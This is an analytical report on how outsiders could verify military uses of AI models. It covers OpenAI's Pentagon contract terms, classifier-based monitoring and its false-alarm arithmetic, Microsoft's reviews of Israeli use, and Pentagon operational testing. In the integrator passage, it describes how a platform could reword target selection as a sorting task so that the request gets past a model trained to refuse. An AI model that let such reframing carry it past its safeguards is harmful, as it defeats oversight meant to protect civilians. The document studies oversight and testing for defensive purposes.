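Two systems with identical weights can still behave differently, because the guardrails also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), the score at which a classifier blocks a request, the tools the model can use and the data it can search. An administrator could switch off a filter without changing the weights. The testers therefore also need a dated list of these settings, and should rerun a sample of their test prompts on the live system. A hash mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Engineers often compress a model to fit different hardware, which changes the hash but may hardly change the behaviour. Only new tests can show whether the behaviour has changed.

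Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new material) is the most direct way for a deployed model to become different from the one that was tested. A ministry might fine-tune a model on its own reports to teach it military vocabulary, but even harmless training material can weaken a model's refusals. If the reports are secret, the supplier may be unable to see what changed its model or to test the result.

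Updates, even improvements, also mean that the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. A supplier that can update its classifiers at any time can block a new jailbreak within hours of finding it, but the ministry may not hear about small changes. A practical rule would be to log every change, rerun a short set of tests each time, and run a full test after any change to the weights.

An integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into a larger platform, can defeat a guardrail without changing the model. Scientific American reports that Claude reached classified systems in late 2024 through a Palantir platform. On an integrator's platform, the user may never write a prompt. An officer might click "nominate" on a map, and the software might then ask the model to sort twelve objects by how closely they match a description. Because the prompt would describe only a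 sorting task, it could get past a model trained to refuse to choose targets. Testers would miss this if they used only the model's ordinary chat window, so they have to click the platform's buttons and read the prompts it generates.

Contractual limits can disappear at the same point. Tillipman notes that the integrator may have its own commercial agreement with the developer, with different rights and restrictions from any agreement between the developer and the government. A checker who reads only the developer's government contract may therefore miss the terms that apply.

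### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives an unusually detailed public account of its guardrails for classified work. OpenAI published it on February 28 and added new surveillance terms on March 2. The company says that it keeps full control of its safety stack, runs its models only in the cloud, has cleared staff "in the loop" and will not supply models with the guardrails off. It criticises other AI companies for reducing their technical guardrails in national security work and relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism is fair in the case of Claude Gov, since the California court found that Anthropic was unable to enforce its bans.

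OpenAI also published extracts from the contract, which differ from its three "red lines".

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Published contract terms, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use to direct them | No use to "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | No use for automated ones | No use for those that need a human decision-maker's approval under the same authorities |
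| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with listed laws; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance |

The contract is narrower than the red lines on weapons and decisions. On surveillance, the March wording is broader than the red line because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance, but it covers only intentional surveillance.

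The difference matters most for weapons. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If policy did not require human control over a particular weapon, the published clause would not prohibit OpenAI's model from directing it. The principles that OpenAI issued in July could also permit this, because they require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration, but not to approve each action. OpenAI considers the principles consistent with its red lines. A checker who found a drone, directed by the model, choosing among vehicles inside an approved area would probably call it a breach of the red line but might well not call it a breach of the principles.

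Borderline cases have already come up. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), OpenAI's models were to translate spoken commands into digital instructions in a Pentagon project on autonomous drone swarms. The company said its usage policy allowed this. That may be right, since translating an officer's order is different from choosing what to attack, but someone has to decide whether the policy allows such a use before a classifier can enforce that decision.

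OpenAI is confident that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this contract, because such weapons would need a model on the device itself. Cloud-only deployment rules out a drone that carries the model and keeps fighting after it loses its radio link, and it makes the model easier to monitor and cut off. But Bloomberg Government notes that cloud networks could also run automated decision-making, and a model in a data centre could choose targets for a weapon that stays connected.

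### What "independently verify" can mean

OpenAI says that its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. If this works, OpenAI would not have to rely on the Pentagon's account of how it uses the models, which would be a real advance on Anthropic's position. OpenAI would need to see the prompts, or at least the flagged ones, understand the operations behind them, and have enough staff with security clearances to read them.

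The published extracts do not specify any of this. OpenAI's July principles accept that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited". The principles apply to many governments, so this may not describe the Pentagon's networks. But a company with limited visibility can verify only what it sees. The claim also began as a prediction, since OpenAI's tools were still not running on the classified networks on May 1, though work was under way, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

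For outsiders, OpenAI's verification is still a first-party check of its own safeguards, and the company is monitoring a customer that pays it. If OpenAI reported no violations, an outsider would want to know how many prompts its classifiers had scanned and flagged, how many of the flagged prompts a person had read, and how often the classifiers miss a real violation. In October, OpenAI told California's governor that it supports annual independent audits of AI developers, Broadband Breakfast reports. An audit could supply these figures, but only if the Pentagon gave the auditor access to the network.

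### Objections to the contract

Tillipman's point that the government interprets its own any-lawful-use clauses also applies to the limits in OpenAI's contract. The March ban on domestic surveillance, for example, opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". This could merely reinforce the ban, or it could limit the ban to surveillance the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published text favours the second reading.

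OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the government cannot loosen the limits by rewriting those laws and policies. That would help if the full text confirms it. The published extracts give an exact date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they also refer to "applicable" directives and "Department policy" without dates. Even if a law's wording stays fixed, the government's lawyers can reinterpret what it allows.

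Tillipman also objects to the word "intentionally". An analyst who uses the model to study a foreign network may get back the names and movements of Americans who were in contact with it. If nobody set out to watch those Americans, the government can argue that no domestic surveillance took place. The qualifier has a purpose, since foreign intelligence work regularly picks up information about Americans and an absolute ban could make much of that work a breach. The March amendment closes one gap by covering personal data that the department buys commercially, but it prohibits "deliberate" tracking, which raises the same difficulty.

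Either word is hard for a checker to apply, because logs show what an analyst asked and what the model answered, but not why the analyst asked. To establish that, the checker would need orders, emails and interviews, which the Pentagon holds. Tillipman suggests defining surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products, or treating each one as an event with its own rules. For instance, a contract could require a log entry whenever an answer identifies an American, and an inspector could count those entries without guessing at anyone's motives.

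By comparison, one of the March assurances would be easy to check. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use the service without a new agreement. A cleared inspector could compare the list of user accounts with the agencies' staff lists. (The inspector would also have to look for people passing requests through colleagues elsewhere in the department.)

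OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman replies that this would come too late, since the forbidden use would already have happened. Termination might also not be possible. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

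The safety stack could block a forbidden use as it is attempted, and Tillipman accepts that it may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. But the contract also allows "all lawful purposes", and it is unclear which term prevails if the stack blocks something lawful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would not force the company to override a model's refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. But in his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Altman also said he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The stack needs to be checked repeatedly because it lasts only while the department tolerates it.

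### The missing text

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle with the whole contract. The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's AI deals and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. In OpenAI's amended contract of February 27, the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, which presumably explains who monitors what.

The documents also led to a dispute over which version the parties had signed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract version numbered P00003 that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version P00003. OpenAI says it rejected the refusal-rate wording, which came from an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the signed contract does not contain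 it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation.

OpenAI's account is plausible, since negotiators often reuse a version number. But The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. If a news organisation with a lawsuit and 400 pages of records can't be sure which refusal terms the two sides signed, other outsiders are unlikely to be able to check whether the model meets them.

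### The case against a supplier's veto

The Pentagon objects to limits set by suppliers on the grounds that a private company should not control lawful military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in February that the department would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as quoted by Security Management. He described the demand to permit all lawful uses as a common-sense way to avoid jeopardising operations and putting troops at risk.

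This is a serious argument, because a commander can't plan around a tool that may stop working halfway through an operation if its developer disapproves. Voters also can't replace a company's board the way they can replace a government that makes bad decisions about war. OpenAI accepts much of this. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company's role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. Altman told employees more bluntly that they do not get to make operational decisions.

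The argument is much stronger against letting a supplier stop an operation than against letting independent inspectors see the records. A classifier that flags a prompt without blocking it delays nobody, and an inspector who reads the flag a week later does not interfere with the operation, though it may be over by then. The Pentagon could therefore refuse suppliers a veto and still let someone outside the chain of command see the logs.

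The Pentagon seems to have accepted a fair amount of technical control from OpenAI. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says it runs the safety stack itself and can update it. If both descriptions are accurate, Anthropic, which the Pentagon excluded, had less power to interrupt an operation than OpenAI, which replaced it.

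### Terms that other suppliers accepted in May

The Pentagon's announcement of May 1 gave one condition for all eight suppliers, "lawful operational use". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some were already on contract and others were still settling the details. OpenAI said its deal was the one it had announced earlier in the year. Most of what is known about the other deals comes from unnamed people.

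Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), which cites reporting by The Information. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on aspirational language. The adjustable settings matter as much to a checker as the missing veto, because the Pentagon would learn little from a test of Google's filters once somebody had asked Google to change them. The checker would need a dated record of every request and of what Google did in response.

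Nvidia went further and agreed not to impose any usage policy or model licence that restricts the Pentagon beyond what US law requires, and its terms cover the development of autonomous weapons, a person familiar with the agreement told Bloomberg. The Pentagon's use is supposed to respect Americans' civil liberties, but the reported terms include no clear arrangements for monitoring this. If the Pentagon holds a model's weights and runs it alone, it can retrain the model without Nvidia's knowledge. It could also help verification by giving cleared testers complete access to the model without needing Nvidia's permission.

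SecurityWeek reported that one company, which the Associated Press did not name, obtained terms that call for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Very little is public about the terms for SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July, so outsiders could not test one.

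Warren said that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. She asked for the full text, any differences between the eight companies' terms, and the department's process for validating AI-generated targeting information. The answers would show whether an analyst could avoid one supplier's limits by switching to another supplier's model. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received on xAI and Google, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which may contain one.

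### Finding 100 bad prompts among 10 million

Even a supplier that could see all use of its model would struggle to find rare violations. The Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, handled tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to DefenseScoop, so 10 million prompts is realistic for a large military system. Suppose 100 of those 10 million prompts break the rules, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would then have to find 90 real violations among about 100,000 false alarms.

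| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Allowed | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

Reviewers would face about 100,000 flags, of which 90 are real, or roughly one in 1,100. At two minutes a flag, reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years' work for one person. A reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

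For half of the flags to be real, the classifier's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.0009 per cent. Operators could raise the score needed for a flag, but the classifier would then miss more violations. They could instead have a slower, more thorough program recheck the flagged prompts. If this second program kept 90 per cent of the real violations and only 1 per cent of the false alarms, reviewers would receive 81 real flags and about 1,000 false ones, which two people could read in a few days. That estimate assumes the two programs make unrelated mistakes, which is probably wrong because they are likely to misclassify the same innocent prompts.

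Grouping the flags by user helps more when violations cluster. Suppose one office sent 1,000 prompts, including all 100 bad ones. The classifier would flag about 99 of that office's prompts, or 10 per cent, compared with an average of 1 per cent for other offices, and a reviewer could spot the office in minutes. If 100 people each broke the rules once, there would be no such pattern. A surveillance programme is more likely to resemble the first case, but an integrator's platform might send every office's requests through a single account, which would hide the difference between offices.

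The auditor also has to find out whether the classifier really catches 90 per cent of violations. Reading unflagged prompts at random is unlikely to help, because a sample of 10,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of containing any of the ten violations the classifier missed. The auditor could do better by planting known violations. If testers used ordinary accounts to send 200 forbidden requests and the classifier flagged 180, its true rate for requests of that kind would be somewhere between 85 and 94 per cent. The testers could also record whether anyone read the flags, how long this took and what happened next. They would learn much less about violations that look innocent, like the question about cars at one address.

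Someone then has to be allowed to read the flags. The May agreements cover networks up to the Pentagon's strictest level, for top secret and other highly sensitive information, and a flagged prompt may include the name of an informant or the time of a raid. Readers must have a clearance and also need the information for their work, so OpenAI's cleared researchers might be able to read flags from one office and not from another. The Pentagon's reviewers could get permission more easily, but they work for the organisation whose conduct they would be judging.

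OpenAI says in its July principles that government oversight officials with suitable authority, expertise and access should be able to see how the technology is used in high-risk deployments. An inspector general's office could do this work if it had enough technical staff and permission to enter each compartment of the network. It could also publish totals, such as 10 million prompts scanned, 1,081 flags read, 81 violations confirmed and 79 referred for action, so that Congress could see that the monitoring exists and that somebody acts on it.

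### Microsoft's two reviews of Israeli military use

There is one well-documented case of a supplier investigating how a military customer used its cloud. In May 2025, after employees and the press had raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its work for Israel's defence ministry and had hired an unnamed outside firm to help establish the facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said they had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure cloud or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service.

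Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies ran. The result therefore meant only that Microsoft had not found misuse in the places it could look, though many people presumably took it to mean that there was none.

In August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store a vast collection of recorded phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews, including with people from Israeli intelligence. Some of these sources said the recordings had helped the military choose bombing targets. Microsoft said the allegations were precise enough to merit a full and urgent review, and appointed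 the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, with technical help from a consultancy.

On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the second review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of a ministry unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The rest of its work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, was unaffected.

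Microsoft did not read the ministry's data in either review, because it had promised its customers privacy. The second review relied on the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. This suggests the first reviewers might have found the same evidence if they had known where to look. The Guardian also reported that some executives feared employees in Israel had not been fully open with the first reviewers.

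Sources inside the customer gave the reporters information that Microsoft lacked. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that Microsoft's privacy commitments had prevented it from obtaining that information itself. A supplier to a classified US network could be worse placed than Microsoft was, because it might not even have storage and billing records in which to spot an unusual pattern, and its customer's staff could go to prison for talking to a reporter.

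Microsoft could switch off its services to the surveillance programme, which Anthropic says it cannot do with Claude on the Pentagon's networks. But according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre in early August, within days of the first article. Microsoft had no way to find out whether the programme continued on another company's cloud.

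## Military test offices as an independent check

Armed forces have their own testers, who can give a system to ordinary soldiers, send them on a realistic mission and record what goes wrong. In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work across the Pentagon. DOT&E's checks are second-party, but Congress set up the office to be independent of the officials who buy weapons.

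### Why Congress created the office

The Senate voted 91 to 5 in 1983 to create DOT&E. According to an August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), M16 malfunctions in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had exposed long-standing weaknesses in how the Pentagon tested its weapons.

Weapon programme managers have reasons to test the weapon gently, because a bad result can delay the programme, cost it money and damage their careers. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to DOT&E's responsibilities, which means shooting at vehicles and aircraft to see whether their crews would survive. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, according to Military Times.

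DOT&E's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to programme managers. If a report is classified or restricted, the law requires the director to give Congress an unrestricted version at the same time. In the IEEE standard's terms, DOT&E has technical independence because its staff don't build the systems. It also has a good deal of managerial independence, but less financial independence, because the Secretary can cut its staff and budget.

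Some tests also depend on money from the organisation under test, which can avoid a bad result by not paying for the test. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs several of the Pentagon's network projects, did not pay for operational tests of its system for controlling who can log in to what. The agency does not intend to pay for tests of a later part of the system either.

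### From the developer's tests to a report

If the hypothetical targeting assistant became a US programme under DOT&E's oversight, the supplier would test it against the specification, and government engineers would run developmental tests to find faults while they were still cheap to fix. The programme's managers would also write a master plan listing the planned tests and the money, equipment and people they required.

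DOT&E can reject a test plan. It looks for realistic users, threats and terrain, a version of the system like the one troops will get, and simulations checked against reality. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, DOT&E approved 28 master plans or test strategies and rejected one. It also approved 87 plans for individual tests, often with conditions.

In the operational test, soldiers from a typical unit use the system while others play the enemy. The armed service's own testers usually run the event, and DOT&E's staff observe it and do their own analysis. The law bars the contractor's employees from taking part except in roles they would have in combat. That rule may be hard to apply to AI companies. OpenAI's contract papers allow it to station engineers with combatant commands, so a supplier could argue that its engineers fall under that exception for combat roles.

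DOT&E then reports on whether the testing was adequate and how well a unit equipped with the system performed. A system is "effective" if the unit can complete its mission with it, "suitable" if it is reliable enough and people can use and maintain it, and "survivable" if it withstands attack, including cyberattack. For the largest programmes, full production cannot legally begin until DOT&E has submitted its report. A bad report does not block the purchase, but it informs the Secretary and Congress of the system's problems.

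| DOT&E's judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Most of the other systems failed outright, and the rest passed in part. These poor results, for equipment that had already been through its developers' tests, are the best argument for having a separate office. They don't show that weapons became worse in 2025, because if the true share of effective systems were still 53 per cent, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective ones about one time in five.

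DOT&E judged the testing itself fully adequate for only 16 of 26 systems. In ten reports, DOT&E could not reach a full verdict because early tests had produced too little data. One cause of inadequate testing was that the tested system differed from the one the troops would receive.

### Checks that contradicted the programme

The Pentagon began installing RevX, the billing part of its electronic health record system, in September 2022. By March 2024 the whole system was running at every major military hospital and clinic, but DOT&E reported in February 2025 that RevX was not effective for end-to-end billing. Doctors could record treatment and coders could classify it, but front-desk staff left out information required for billing, and the software had no efficient way to correct the claims.

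The front-desk staff had too little training, so a test of the software alone would have missed part of the problem. The verdict also came nearly a year after the Pentagon finished installing the system. The programme's managers have since dealt with several of the findings, and they planned another test for fiscal year 2026.

In September 2025 an Army security review criticised the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army had presented NGC2 as a model of fast buying. The prototype was being built by a team that included Palantir and Microsoft and was led by the defence technology company Anduril. In a memo that Reuters reported the following month, the Army's chief technology officer called the prototype "very high risk" and said the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what users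 were doing, or verify that the software was secure.

Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer said the review had helped to find and mitigate weaknesses. These statements may all be true, since software can change a great deal in a month and Palantir's platform was only one part of the prototype. But the suppliers' assurances about the newer version would also need checking. The public could compare the memo with these responses only because reporters had obtained it.

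### What AI makes harder

Operational testing works best on a system that stays the same long enough to test. Even conventional software may not, as the F-35 fighter shows. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2025 the latest software for the newer version of the aircraft's computers was unsuitable for dedicated operational tests. The software for the older version was unusable for most of the year because it was unstable, it lacked some capabilities and new faults kept appearing, so dedicated tests of it began only in September.

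Language models change faster than fighter software. At least 16 months passed between the RevX test and DOT&E's report on it, which would be far too slow under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. A fielded system can also get worse without an update if the data it receives change. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, noted in 2022 that fielded AI therefore needs continuous monitoring, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

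A general-purpose model can also do far more jobs than anyone can test. An anti-tank missile has one main job, but officers might use the same language model to summarise reports and compare plans of attack. DOT&E already lists untested uses among the limitations of its tests of ordinary systems.

Testers can save effort with a method called design of experiments, which DOT&E strongly favours. They change several conditions at once, in a planned pattern, so that each trial provides information about all of them. Suppose the targeting assistant's performance might depend on six conditions with two settings each, such as snow or no snow and rested or tired operators. Testing a well-chosen 16 of the 64 possible combinations is enough to estimate the average effect of each condition, because each setting appears in eight of them. But if a fault appears in only one of the 64, there is a three-in-four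 chance that the tests will miss it, and an enemy would look for that combination, as a red team does.

A commercial model also has no military specification to verify it against, such as a limit on how often it may misread an intelligence report. Operational testers are better placed than most to deal with this, because they judge how well missions go. They could give the model to one headquarters and have a similar one work without it, then compare how long each took and how many wrong targets each approved. Somebody would still have to decide before the test how many wrong targets would count as failure, or officials could call almost any result a success.

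In its annual report, DOT&E discusses AI mostly as something it needs to prepare for. It says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes experts in software integration and data analysis, and that recruiting and training in AI need investment. It wants realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems, and it wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, often through well-designed surveys. The report has no entry for Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project for finding objects in imagery, though DOT&E may have examined it in classified work.

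To keep up with fast-changing software, DOT&E plans to use data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's tests and early use in the field. It also hopes to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. This approach is probably the only practical way to check a model that changes every few months, but it would make DOT&E more dependent on data collected by the contractor.

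### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version issued in January 2023 has five main requirements:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Weapons must go through rigorous verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational tests, including against an enemy who adapts.
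- A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Testers must check the system again after changes to its software.
- Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent military need.

The limits on time and area are well suited to testing because a drone either stays within them or doesn't. "Appropriate" human judgement is much harder to test, and the directive sets no acceptable failure rate. The senior reviews also exempt weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, so the hypothetical assistant would probably be exempt even if tired operators accepted nearly everything it proposed.

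The reviews therefore depend on what counts as autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

A presidential memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public as of December 5.

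The Pentagon could have revised the directive without announcing it. In April it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what to attack, without disclosing the change. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The new one envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

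An operational test could measure how well human monitoring prevents mistakes. Testers might insert 20 wrong targets into a long exercise and count how many the operators stopped in time. Stopping 19 would show that the human is a real safeguard, while stopping only six would show that having a human in the loop does not prevent many mistakes.

A new organisation may soon do some of this testing. On September 30 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. A joint task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The armed services already have their own test teams, so this would not be unusual, but the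 command would be judging weapons it wanted to use. That would make it more important for DOT&E to have enough staff to oversee the tests.

### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end all contractor support within seven days. He also replaced its acting director. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that were slowing the delivery of weapons, as Military Times reported. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

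From January to June 2026, GAO examined the results for its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its auditors compared DOT&E's staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials at DOT&E and elsewhere in the Pentagon. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that supplied DOT&E's contract analysts and stored its test data. The Pentagon saw a draft and offered technical comments.

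The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, but not all of the 126 had been filled. Before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked at DOT&E, so the planned cut was about 63 per cent of civilian staff and 76 per cent of authorised civilian posts. This helps explain why published descriptions of the cut range from "more than 50%" to 74 per cent.

DOT&E later regained some posts, reaching 45 by September 2025, and still had 45 in January 2026. The cyber group was back to nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare group had five of 19. DOT&E also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times. The directorate's work presumably included AI.

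The list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and that DOT&E had decided others no longer needed oversight. In July 2025, for example, DOT&E removed a chemical weapons detector because development had stabilised, although the programme had not finished retesting its upgrades. Even with the shorter list, programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four.

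Many new systems were never on the list. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more of them. DOT&E's staff told GAO that the armed services might use fast tracks to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Cheap AI tools may also be left off the list, because programmes qualify through their cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or a critical fighting capability. A $20 million targeting assistant would have to qualify under one of the last two, which leaves more to DOT&E's discretion.

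The remaining staff said they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. The end of the support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. GAO concluded that the cuts limit how widely and how closely DOT&E can check weapons. In a small example from its own annual report, DOT&E could not observe a cyber test of the Pentagon's office software in August 2025 because it was short of staff.

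GAO identified a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but found no case of this happening. Some of its evidence came from employees who had seen colleagues lose their jobs and would naturally want the posts restored. The lack of a known case isn't very reassuring, though, because a smaller office will document fewer faults even if there are more of them.

Hegseth acknowledged a trade-off in November 2025, when he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This makes sense when troops urgently need something and can cope with its faults. A reconnaissance drone that crashes one time in ten may be much better than no drone. The argument is weaker for a system that fails in ways its users can't see, such as a targeting assistant that confidently proposes the wrong building. The savings are also small, at about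 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon has proposed to spend in 2027.

Congress has partly pushed back by requiring the Secretary, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Congress also ordered DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but DOT&E had not done so by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations but raised the question of whether the law should explicitly put fast-track programmes under DOT&E's oversight, a narrower step than the bills that would require reviews before fielding.

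### The withdrawn test reports

By July 31, 2026, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from public view, including some that had been online for years. Readers now need a Pentagon identity card, which soldiers and many contractors have but most journalists, academics and voters don't.

A defence official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them, arguing that the public needs to know whether expensive weapons work and are safe. Gabe Murphy of the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense found it "suspicious" that the Pentagon had made deep cuts to DOT&E before asking for a huge budget increase.

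The official's concern is reasonable. An analyst could already combine hundreds of separate findings by hand, but AI does it faster and may spot connections that people miss. The 2025 report, for example, describes gaps in the Pentagon's test ranges and shortages of realistic targets. But foreign intelligence services have presumably kept copies of the old reports, so removing them now will achieve little. Future reports could leave out details that would help an enemy, but the finding that hospital receptionists needed more training on RevX would hardly do so.

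The withdrawal also makes DOT&E's own work harder to check. Outsiders could compare results across years, and so could see that the 2025 results were poor but could have been due to chance. Congress can still get the reports, but its members will hear less from the engineers, former officers and campaigners who used to read them and point out what mattered.

### The Responsible AI Division

DOT&E examines weapons of every kind. The Pentagon also has a small group that deals only with AI, the Responsible AI Division of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The division's task is to speed up the adoption of AI by building trust in it through assessment, testing and monitoring. It therefore partly promotes the technology, and it is much less independent than DOT&E.

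GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how well this arrangement worked. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. In 2022 it drew up 64 lines of work to put its ethical principles for AI into practice, including tools and procedures for each stage of a system's life. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 were still incomplete, according to Military Times, and in February only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled.

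The division had also set up a council where parts of the Pentagon could sort out shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four Pentagon organisations said closer collaboration might have eased difficulties they had during that period. The council could address problems such as offices interpreting the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

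GAO surveyed ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each, including projects for target recognition and surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, since every weapon has such risks and teams have to look for them.

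Ten selected projects can't show how common these gaps are among the 378, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The answers also came from people involved in the projects, who had little reason to make the projects look worse than they were. The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for anyone hoping to check a system after it is fielded, because monitoring usually has to be planned before engineers decide what the system will record.

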